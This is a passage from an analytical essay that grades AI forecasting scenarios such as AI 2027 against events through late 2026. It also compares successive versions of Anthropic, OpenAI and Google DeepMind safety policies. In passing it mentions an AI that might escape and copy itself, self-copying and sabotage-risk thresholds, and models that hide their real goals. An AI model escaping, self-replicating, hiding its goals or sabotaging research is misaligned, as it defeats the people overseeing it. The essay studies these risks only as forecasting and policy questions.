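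FutureSearch matches Mythos to two passages. The first, set in late 2025, describes how training a model to code also makes it good at hacking. The second, set in January 2027, describes a model that might be able to escape and copy itself, which FutureSearch says Mythos could not yet do. Mythos was several months late by the first passage and up to nine months early by the second. The tracker, which used the later part of the story, counted it as about a year early. A grader who doesn't fix the match in advance can therefore change the result by picking a different passage.

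Other parallels are looser still. In the scenario, the leading company sidelines or dismisses some "AI safety sympathizers" in May 2027. In February 2026, the US defence secretary designated all of Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a judge then blocked the designation. FutureSearch reasonably sees the same political logic in both, but the scenario would not have led a reader to prepare for a dispute between the government and a leading developer. FutureSearch also found little sign of the large role the scenario gives China. After these comparisons, it moved its own forecast for superhuman coders by only one year, from 2032 to 2031, so it evidently didn't treat the parallels as strong evidence about dates.

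### From a pace to a date

Dividing the scenario's interval by the pace gives the time from publication to the event, and so its date. An event that the scenario places in September 2027, 29 months after publication, would arrive as follows.

| Pace | Months after publication | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29 | September 2027 |
| 90% | 32 | December 2027 |
| 80% | 36 | April 2028 |
| 70% | 41 | September 2028 |
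| 65% | 45 | January 2029 |

The August range of 70% to 90% therefore covers nine months, which is longer than many companies take to produce a new model.

A scenario can also run late by a fixed amount. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that nearly everything the scenario had predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and estimated that progress was about one month behind. If the delay stays at one month, the event predicted for month 29 will happen in month 30. But taking five months to cover four months of the scenario is also a pace of 80%, which would put the same event in month 36. This single observation is consistent with both dates, and only later observations can show whether the delay is growing.

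If progress is accelerating, a constant multiplier based on the average pace so far also predicts too late a date, because it ignores the current pace and how it is changing. Suppose the pace was 60% of the scenario's in April 2025 and rose steadily to 90% by August 2026. It averaged 75% over those 16 months, so 12 months of the scenario have happened and 17 remain before an event at month 29. At a constant 75%, those 17 months take almost 23, and the event arrives in June 2028. If the pace keeps rising at the same rate, they take about 16, and the event arrives in December 2027.

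The measures from 2025 are also little help in predicting how fast progress will accelerate once AI does most of the research, so progress could still be fast after a late start. The group's rescaled scenario, which allows for slower growth in computing power and research staff, has automated coding in mid-2028 and superintelligence in mid-2030. In February, Kokotajlo expected automated coding later, in 2029, but thought superintelligence would follow in about a year. Both forecasts put superintelligence at about the same time, but a government that starts preparing when coding is automated would have two years under the first and about one under the second.

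### The authors' own dates

During 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues pushed their median estimates for the arrival of highly capable AI later. In 2026 they moved them earlier again. The dates below are for the automation of coding, which the authors define as the point when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to program.

| Forecast as of | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
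|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | about mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead explained the April change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). New models had kept up the fast growth in task length, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also lowered his requirement for automating coding from models that could complete three-year tasks 80% of the time to models that could complete one-year tasks at the same rate, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. The second change rests on his judgement of a model's usefulness, so a reader who thought the model less useful would get a later date from the same measurements.

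A company that took Kokotajlo's January date as its deadline for preparing safeguards would have lost about two years of preparation time by August. But for planning purposes, the forecasts are more stable than their medians suggest. In August, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead had medians up to 26 months apart, but each gave a 10% chance that AI would automate coding by a date no later than June 2027. Someone preparing for a severe risk would plan for that 10% date rather than the median, and the three nearly agree on it.

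The group aims to publish these updates every quarter. The second update of 2026 is labeled "Q2.5" in its title because it was late, as its authors were busy finishing *AI 2040*. The August forecasts are explicitly conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier forecasts were unclear about this, so part of any shift from them may come from the clearer question.

The group's online forecasting model lets readers replace the authors' assumptions with their own. A simplified version uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the model tracks uplift minus one and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that automated coding corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which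 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the model predicts automated coding in May 2028.

A reader who trusts METR's productivity measurements more than programmers' own impressions might start from an uplift of 1.2. Uplift minus one must then grow from 0.2 to 19, which takes nearly 33 months and moves the date to May 2029. With Kokotajlo's starting figure but a doubling time of three and a half months, the date is November 2027. A planner who keeps the model and its inputs can redo the forecast when new evidence arrives, without waiting for the authors.

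### The reversal of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, the group published an update prompted by METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which had come out five days earlier and drew on unusually deep access to the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, that anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate would be unsurprising, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase.

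Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, the same group had placed reality well behind the scenario. In the August forecasts, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI so good at research that a company would prefer it to the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given such an AI only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

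The update also shows how much the date depends on acceleration. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher between July and the end of 2027. When the group kept only the runs of its full model that matched METR's estimate, and let AI speed up its own development further, the median was February 2027. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the report, calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that compounding acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year.

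Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was also quite uncertain about how to interpret what it saw. The many forecasts that moved in November are not independent of one another either. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected revised predictions from several prominent forecasters, along with the views of many sceptics. Most of the revisions responded to the same METR report, so if that report is wrong, they will probably be wrong together.

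Data on ordinary work at AI companies point the other way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with the length of tasks that AI completes in practice at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the scenario's figure was 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. Estimates from current models' test performance were also too high, by factors of 33 and 41, so most of the gap comes from the difference between tidy test problems and real work. The scenario was only about three times above the test-based estimates, equivalent to a delay of six or seven months if task length doubles every four months.

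In the same month, *AI 2027* was five months too slow on one measure and at least six months too fast on another. Planners need to identify which measure their decisions depend on. Task length in real work matters to an employer choosing which jobs to hand over to AI. The speed of research inside the leading companies matters more to a government that fears losing control of the technology.

### Who learns of an update

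The text of *AI 2027* had not changed by September 2026. In November 2025 the authors had added a note near the top to stop readers from taking 2027 as their median. The note linked to their "latest forecasts", but in September 2026 the link still led to those from January. Someone who followed it would have missed the April and August updates and seen a median of 2029 when Kokotajlo's was already 2027.

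Keeping the original intact makes sense, because nobody can grade a forecast that keeps changing. But a page can preserve the old text and still show the current forecast above it automatically. The scenario also came out as a PDF, an audio recording and a video, and a copy saved in the summer of 2025 has no note. Versions of the faulty graph were still circulating online after it was corrected, and a reader of the February grading asked the AI Futures Project to explain dates in them.

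In January 2026, AI Futures Project tried to clear up the confusion with a post about how its forecasts had changed, subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings". Posts like this reach people who already follow the group's blog, but someone who read the scenario once and used it in a presentation has no reason to come back. Emailing a notice to organisations that cite the scenario would reach more of the people who rely on it.

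A year in the title makes the problem worse. It makes the scenario easy to remember and check, but many people will take the year as the whole prediction, although Kokotajlo's own median was a year later. If the intelligence explosion comes in 2029, they may already have discarded the document. The authors also think in terms of the title, and subtitled their November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

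### *Situational Awareness* by type of claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, has been tested against events for longer than *AI 2027*. It makes fewer dated predictions, but on a wider range of subjects. The verdicts in this table come from the two-year scorecard of mid-2026.

| Type of claim | Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Models outdo college graduates at knowledge work by 2025–26 | On track |
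| Capability | AGI by 2027 | Open |
| Inputs | Computing power and better methods each give a threefold gain every year | On track |
| Spending | Investment heads towards a trillion dollars | Ahead |
| Revenue | About $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | Behind, no formal grade |
| Open models | Openly available models fade and US companies keep their lead | Wrong |
| Government | The US starts a formal AGI project by 2027–28 | Open |

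Aschenbrenner's most accurate predictions were about spending and computing power, which companies control directly. Companies set the budgets for these years ahead, so an extrapolation is likely to hold for a while. His prediction about open models depended on what competitors would do. He expected American companies to guard their methods and leave other developers behind, but Chinese developers released open models only three to six months behind the best private ones.

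Graders disagree about the worst error. In an evaluation from March 2026, it was the revenue prediction, because the highest estimate at the time was $60 billion a year. One commenter thought this harsh, since the estimate was within a factor of two of the prediction and the deadline was still months away. In the two-year scorecard, the worst error was the prediction about open models. The scorecard's author admits that this depends on how one reads the essay, because the best models did remain private. The verdict will change back to "open" if open models fall more than 18 months behind the best private ones for two generations in a row. The verdict on AGI also dates from before METR's November estimate. It was left open because AI had not shown it could do research unaided from start to finish, and that reason may not hold much longer.

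Anthropic's Claude did much of the research for both evaluations. That makes grading easy enough to repeat every few months, but it also means that two seemingly independent graders may overlook the same things.

### A five-year test

Kokotajlo's August 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, describes each year from 2022 to 2026. That period has now reached its end, but the periods covered by the two later scenarios have not. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024.

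| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Share fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |

Accuracy fell for later years, as one would expect when each year of a story builds on the one before, but nearly half of the predictions for the third year were right. One of these correct predictions was that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and one model that year used about 3 × 10²⁵. The grader also rated how hard each prediction had been, from common knowledge to things no trend suggested. Such ratings are a good way to counter padding with safe predictions. Every prediction that proved wrong had been at least moderately speculative.

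The grader, however, spent only about an hour on the verdicts and relied mostly on intuition. Several scores changed after Lifland, Kokotajlo's later co-author, commented on them. Some items, such as "the hype is building", are also easy to get right in a field that is attracting money.

*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) goes through the rest of the essay's predictions in a conversation with Kokotajlo. The essay correctly predicted that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant. It predicted that hundreds of millions of people would be talking to chatbots, when the real number was already in the billions. It also predicted that chip factories would open much faster than they did, and that AI propaganda would split the internet into separate services for different political groups. Kokotajlo conceded that he was probably wrong about propaganda, but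 added that its effect might be just as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing. If an author can defend a prediction that way, no evidence would ever count against it, and it should not be on a scorecard.

The grader thought the essay's technical claims were generally more accurate than its claims about society. This matters because strategy documents usually take both kinds of claim from the same scenario. A government that relied on the essay's predictions about AI agents would have been well prepared, but one that built its policy around the predictions about AI propaganda would have spent money on a problem that, as far as anyone can tell, remained much smaller than predicted.

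The success of the 2021 essay is also weaker support for *AI 2027* than it may seem. Kokotajlo points out that in the earlier essay he had to predict the change from programs that predict text to chatbots, then to models that reason step by step, then to agents. *AI 2027* covers less time but more such changes, including AI taking over its own development. A forecaster who is good at predicting the next few products can still be wrong about that process, which nobody has observed.

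### Which scenarios get graded

People grade *AI 2027* because it became famous, and they went back to the 2021 essay partly because its author later wrote *AI 2027*. If a hundred people had each written a scenario in 2021 with a 5% chance of looking impressive by luck, about five would look impressive now, and readers would rarely hear about the other 95. So a good record from one well-known author is weaker evidence of skill than the same record from someone graders had picked in advance.

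Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared how well different groups forecast the same 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI most. AI researchers underestimated it less. AI company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd is not a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, but he included his own forecasts and found them too slow. By this comparison, a scenario that ran somewhat too fast was still closer than many other forecasts.

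The AI Futures Project has also helped run surveys in which anyone can predict the same set of measures for the coming year. Respondents to the 2025 survey overestimated SWE-bench scores, as *AI 2027* had, and predicted about half of AI companies' actual combined revenue. Surveys like this record forecasts before the outcomes are known, including those of people who never become famous.

A grader also has to decide how to count a miss on an item the author never thought likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to one important detail, the kind of goal that the AI systems acquire. The authors had to choose some goal, and every specific alternative was also unlikely. Even a story of ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance, has only an 11% chance of coming true in full. Counting each step as a firm prediction is therefore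 unfair to the authors, but a reader can't tell from the story which steps the authors thought likely. If the authors had attached a probability to each important step, graders could check whether the steps with an 80% chance happened about 80% of the time.

### Testing policies against a story

Scenario scrutiny is a test in which someone who recommends a policy writes a plausible story of it making the world better. The story's dates don't have to be right. In the version AI Futures Project proposed in October 2025, the writer asks at each stage what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting in their own interests.

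Writing a scenario exposes several kinds of error. Democratic, multinational development of AGI sounds attractive, but its supporters have to decide who would control the computers when they write the story. People who want to beat China to AGI have to explain what the United States would do with its lead, and what China would do in the meantime. People who want to retrain office workers have to explain which jobs are left if AI learns the new jobs too.

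The group wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI became a superhuman programmer. While writing the story that became *AI 2040*, it realised that neither country could verify the other's compliance, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. It therefore added to the story a crash programme to develop that technology years earlier. This changed what the group recommended doing now, and the recommendation holds whether superhuman programmers arrive in 2027 or 2032, provided there is time to finish the work. Kokotajlo discussed *AI 2040* on a Lawfare podcast as an example of using a story to find flaws in a plan.

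The group accepts that a policy can pass the test and still be a bad idea. The same person usually writes both the policy and the story, and can make rivals behave conveniently. The question about everyone's interests is supposed to prevent that, but it works poorly when leaders act on impulse or pride. Writing in detail also makes people more confident, because events they can easily picture seem more probable. The group considers anchoring on a single story perhaps the biggest risk and recommends writing several with different starting conditions.

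Someone who opposes the policy could write one of those stories. Dewar and colleagues' planners described worlds in which an important assumption had failed, and an opponent has a strong reason to look for the most damaging failure. For the proposed pause, that might be China hiding its data centres from inspectors. If the pause fails in that case, hidden data centres are something to watch for, and the policy should state what the United States would do if it found one.

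## What changed in each version of company safety policies

The text of *AI 2027* has stayed the same, but AI companies rewrite their safety policies, sometimes within a month of the previous version. If a company keeps its old versions public, readers can compare them to see which promises it has added, dropped or reworded.

Anthropic's policy offers the most material. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic still listed the ninth version, 3.4, as current.

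### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

| Version | In force from | Days since the last | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | Sets the first thresholds, with lists of required safeguards |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | Replaces fixed tests with arguments; adds a threshold for automated AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | Splits the research threshold in two; adds one for state weapons programmes |
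| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Narrows the security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Rewrites the whole policy |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Rewords the research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | Gives the company's trust more power over external review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Revises a threshold for chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Revises the research threshold again; lets fewer staff see full risk reports |

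The first version of Anthropic's policy lasted almost thirteen months. After the February 2026 rewrite, four more versions followed in 134 days, partly because readers pointed out unclear wording in 3.0, which Anthropic changed within six weeks. Quick corrections help keep a policy current, but people who learned an earlier version have to keep up with the changes.

### Stronger, weaker or just clearer

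The changelog records about 31 separate changes, not counting those in version 3.0, which Anthropic did not list. The changes divide roughly as follows by their effect on the company's obligations.

| Kind of change | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | 5 | Anthropic may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it (3.1) |
| Repair of a measurement | 6 | The research threshold concerns the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity (3.1) |
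| Stronger duty | 7 | The trust can demand an external review (3.2) |
| Weaker duty | 9 | Full evaluations are due every six months instead of every three (2.0) |
| New subject | 2 | AI's help to state weapons programmes (2.1) |
| Unclear | 2 | Anthropic uses internal feedback on risk reports differently (3.1) |

Someone who accepts Anthropic's reasons would count at least three of the nine weaker duties as repairs. One is the six-month schedule, because Anthropic found that the shorter one made its tests worse. A sceptic would instead count two of the repairs as weaker duties. Version 2.0 dropped fixed tests and fixed safety margins because research was overtaking them, but these were the parts an outsider could most easily check. The number of weaker duties is therefore between six and eleven. The count gives a footnote the same weight as a new threshold, and it excludes the rewrite, in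 which Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not.

Anthropic's own descriptions of its policy changes can be misleading. Version 2.0 removed a duty to protect ordinary models against distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on a better one's answers, under a heading that begins "Clarified". Anthropic argued that those models weren't dangerous enough to need the protection. That may be right, but removing a duty is more than a clarification. In the changelog for 3.4, Anthropic wrote that the policy "now requires" it to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, but it previously had to share them with all staff who had regular security clearance.

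Two records of the same version sometimes differ. On its policy page, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned a new promise to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Only the changelog inside the policy records that the company also dropped a promise to define the tests for each level of danger before building models at the level below. For version 3.1, Anthropic mentioned two updates on the page and said they do not "significantly change the substance", but in the changelog it listed three and acknowledged "some substantive changes" to one of them.

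Version 2.2 changed little more than a footnote, but it is the clearest case of Anthropic weakening a requirement. The security standard for more dangerous models required Anthropic to protect their weights from a list of likely thieves that included "internal employees". Until then, the only insiders it had excluded were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated" insiders and defined them by access instead of skill. The term now covered anyone who had standing access to the systems that process the weights or was allowed to request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer applied to the employees best placed to steal the weights, although the main text still listed "internal employees".

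Anthropic mainly argued that the biological danger comes from many people using an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. But one employee who posted stolen weights online would also give many people an unguarded model. The change took effect eight days before Anthropic first applied the standard to a model.

Version 3.4 also differs from version 2.2 in ways that no changelog entry mentions. The weapons thresholds in 2.2 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but those in 3.4 cover only chemical and biological weapons. Version 2.2 had a watch list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, with cyberattacks as its only entry, and 3.4 has no such list. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found it odd that the company's August 2026 report on its models still left cyberattacks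 out of the core threats.

The policy has also dropped a revision trigger, the promise to reconsider every threshold after an upgrade. It still requires the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, to propose updates "as needed". All three changes probably date from the 3.0 rewrite, whose changelog entry is two sentences and a link to a separate post.

### The evaluation schedule

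Version 1.0 required a full round of tests for dangerous capabilities every three months, or sooner if a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round three days late. Version 2.0 then extended the interval to six months.

Anthropic explained in the changelog that the three-month schedule had forced its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. It disclosed the missed deadline only in a separate review of its own compliance, published the same day, which also lists three other shortfalls. The company had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for measuring autonomy with better ones, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, the tests were not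 designed to establish the safety margin the policy required, a sixfold gap in scale between the tested model and a dangerous one.

Anthropic judged that none of the four posed more than a minimal risk. It dealt with three of them by changing the policy. Only the poor testing methods led it to change its practice, by tracking such gaps more closely.

A company should change a rule that makes people rush their tests or keep using bad ones. But if it relaxes every requirement it misses, its compliance record will make its safety work look better than it is. The version history shows that the interval doubled in October 2024, but not why, or whether the company had kept to the old interval. That information came from another document, which the company also wrote.

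The longer interval can reduce a developer's warning time when progress is fast. If a dangerous capability doubles every four months, it grows about 1.7 times between tests three months apart and about 2.8 times between tests six months apart. To be sure of twelve months' notice, a developer testing every three months has to set its trigger at about one thirteenth of the dangerous level, while one testing every six months has to set it at about one twenty-third. The fourfold-compute rule brings some tests forward, but improvements made after the main training run may not set it off.

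Version 3.4 no longer sets an interval for tests. Instead, Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days earlier. Readers may therefore be relying on seven-month-old evidence just before a new report comes out. However, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis for any model that is significantly more capable or riskier.

### The threshold for automated AI research

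The threshold for AI that automates AI research has changed more often than any other provision. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy didn't have one, but it did have a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. Version 2.0 added the research threshold. It also reduced the self-copying threshold to a checkpoint because Anthropic no longer thought those abilities, at the level it had first considered, called for stronger safeguards.

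Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy split the AI research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely, and the upper one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. At the lower threshold, Anthropic had to improve its security and explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that its models were pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic could rule out both thresholds by showing that a model couldn't complete a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours.

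On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold. It admitted that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 merged the two thresholds into one near the upper level. AI would cross it by compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

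So Anthropic removed the lower threshold from its policy while it was struggling to show that its models hadn't reached it. The timing looks bad, but the current policy still serves some of that threshold's purpose through a separate entry for AI systems that might sabotage research. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had also promised to report on the sabotage risk of every clearly stronger model. That promise isn't in the policy, so someone who reads only the changelog won't find it.

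The merged threshold needed two more changes. Readers couldn't tell whether "doubling the rate of progress" meant that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. The second is much easier to reach, because progress also depends on computing power, which doesn't double when researchers' productivity does. Version 3.1 settled on the first meaning. Because gains in AI multiply, doubling the pace much more than doubles a year's gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain, while a year at double the pace brings an 81-fold gain.

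In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that AI does not cross the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown in progress. Suppose that shortages of chips and skilled staff would have slowed progress to 40% of its usual pace without AI, and that AI brings it back to 100%. AI is then making progress two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise be, but the overall pace has not changed. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace might stay steady. The change is defensible, but it also makes the threshold harder to cross. Anthropic conceded in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

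The current wording offers two ways to meet the threshold. The first requires that Anthropic's models be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second requires the company to "observe or expect" progress at twice both the fastest sustained pace it has seen without significant help from AI and the pace it would expect without that help. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration if it continues.

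Experts still disagreed about whether Anthropic had met the threshold. In its August 2026 risk report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the report's private version, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. Cotra read METR's wider assessment in November and concluded that the threshold had been crossed.

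On 10 November, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress. It could do this because the threshold's wording included "expect". A threshold that relied only on observation would leave little lead time, because the research behind a speedup is already finished by the time test results show it. But the decision then rests on forecasts, some of which outsiders aren't allowed to see.

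The policy also doesn't make clear whether the determination triggers its requirement for external review. It requires review of a heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. Anthropic determined that its progress had met this threshold, but in a document dated one day earlier, it wrote that its newest released model probably had not.

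### From lists and fixed tests to arguments

Successive versions have made the thresholds more detailed, as Mowshowitz noticed when reading the August risk report. For example, version 3.4 describes a team with millions of dollars, a model that can stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. But the rules about tests and safeguards have become less detailed.

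Early versions of Anthropic's policy listed the controls that each level of danger required. They also fixed some details of testing, such as using 1% of a model's training compute to draw out its abilities. Version 2.0 replaced the prescribed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold, and replaced many of the listed safeguards with the results they had to achieve. By version 3.4, Anthropic had concluded that a list of controls for future models was "overly rigid". For each threshold, the policy now recommends that developers "make a strong argument" that the risk is low, and suggests measures that the argument will probably need.

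A policy that sets a standard of argument ages more slowly than one that prescribes specific tests, because Anthropic can use the best evidence available without issuing a new version. A policy that still prescribed the saturated biology tests would require Anthropic to run them, even though it would learn almost nothing. The same problem arose on a smaller scale with the autonomy tasks in the 2024 review, where the company may have broken its own policy by improving a test.

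Vague requirements make compliance harder to check. Anthropic could report that it was three days late only because the policy set a date. Nobody can measure how far an argument falls short of "strong", and Anthropic warns that developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is. Version 2.2 still required the company to treat a model as above a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was below it. If the company then couldn't protect the model, even with temporary measures, it had to withdraw the model or delete the weights. A vague test matters less when doubt automatically leads to caution, but the company plans in version 3.4 have no equivalent rule.

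Version 3.4 relies more on outside reviewers. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they comment publicly on the report's reasoning and on what the company removed from the public version. But review is compulsory only in the circumstances described above or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, asks for it. Anthropic and the trust decide whether a report is redacted heavily enough to require review. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company has followed its procedures, but does not judge whether the resulting decisions were sound.

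Some of the lost precision has moved to another document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, where Anthropic sets public goals for itself. In February 2026, for instance, it aimed to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards by 1 January 2027. The method had to work at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the goal's original wording, including the company's "moderate confidence" of success, and records that it finished the work on 6 October.

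Outsiders can at least check whether a goal like that is late. Policies could use this division more widely, keeping a slow-changing standard in the main text and putting dated tests and targets in an annex. But Anthropic doesn't treat its roadmap goals as hard commitments. It has only promised to try not to lower them simply because it can't reach them, so a company that moved its numbers into such an annex would also make them easier to drop.

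### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. In the beta, it rated its models' risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Version 2 kept only the top two levels and tracked three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of areas for further research. It dropped persuasion from the framework and said it would address that risk through its usage rules and its guidelines for model behaviour.

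Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite. Version 3.0 of its framework introduced its first thresholds for harmful manipulation, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. They apply to models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The two companies may have differed more in their definitions than in their evidence. OpenAI had reserved its tracked areas for severe harms that are measurable and either sudden or irreversible, and persuasion often works slowly. Still, someone who read only OpenAI's changelog might have concluded that experts had stopped worrying about persuasion, so a single company's changelog isn't enough to tell whether a risk has receded.

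Google DeepMind has published four versions, at slightly shorter intervals each time.

| Version | Date | Days since the last | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | – | Covers autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | 263 | Adds models that hide their real goals |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | 230 | Adds harmful manipulation; extends oversight of internal use |
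| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | 207 | Adds a class of capability levels; raises security against misuse; merges two risk areas |

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework raised the security requirement for misuse risks by adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminal or terrorist groups to an existing RAND level. Anthropic had narrowed its protection against insiders eleven months earlier. The two standards cover different models and threats, so this doesn't prove that either company is more secure, but it weakens the idea that developers will all adopt the same rule as they learn more. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, rates the new version as an improvement overall but criticises its thin new section on governance and the company's continued reliance on its own judgement.

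### How the companies publish their changes

| | Old versions | Redlines | Reasons for changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lists all nine, with dates | For 2.2 and 3.1 to 3.4 | Changelog and dated notes; a separate post for 3.0 |
| OpenAI, to 2025 | Two separate documents | None | A list of changes in version 2 |
| Google DeepMind | Lists all four, with dates | None on its list | Blog posts |

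Anthropic's practice is the best of the three, but its redlines cover mostly small revisions, and there are none for versions 2.0 and 3.0, which changed the most. A redline of a complete rewrite would be almost unreadable because nearly every line would be marked. A table listing every duty in the old version and whether the new one keeps, moves, weakens or drops it would be more useful. Readers could then have seen that the nuclear threshold and the revision trigger were gone, instead of having to discover it themselves.

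Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed that the company's list of changes also left one out. In the beta, OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models specially trained for each kind of misuse, which gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could do. Version 2 kept that requirement only for models whose weights the company planned to release. Adler found the omission by comparing the two texts, which he could do only because the beta was still available.

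On Google DeepMind's website, *The Frontier Safety Framework* gives the date of every version. But the company's announcement of version 3.0, by Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), is now marked "Updated April 17, 2026", while its opening still begins "Today, we're publishing the third iteration". A reader who quotes the edited announcement may attribute a 2026 decision to 2025. A new post linked to the old one would avoid that. Outside archives provide some protection against lost or altered texts. AGORA, a public collection of AI laws and policies, has separate entries for Google DeepMind's early versions. Its entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* labels the first version "defunct", which should keep readers from mistaking it for current policy.

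An archive of every version of a policy can still omit the most important news about it. Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its research threshold. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was from August. Zinner also compared three drafts of the relevant paragraph in the filing. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already happened. Eight days after that, it removed the statement that none of its current models exceeded the threshold. The policy remained at version 3.4 throughout.

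## What happened when models reached capability thresholds

A company can publish every version of its policy and still ignore the policy when a model gets close to a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to decide whether to follow their policies at that point, and in three cases they disclosed enough for outsiders to compare their actions with their promises. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which had reasons to present their decisions favorably.

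### Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons

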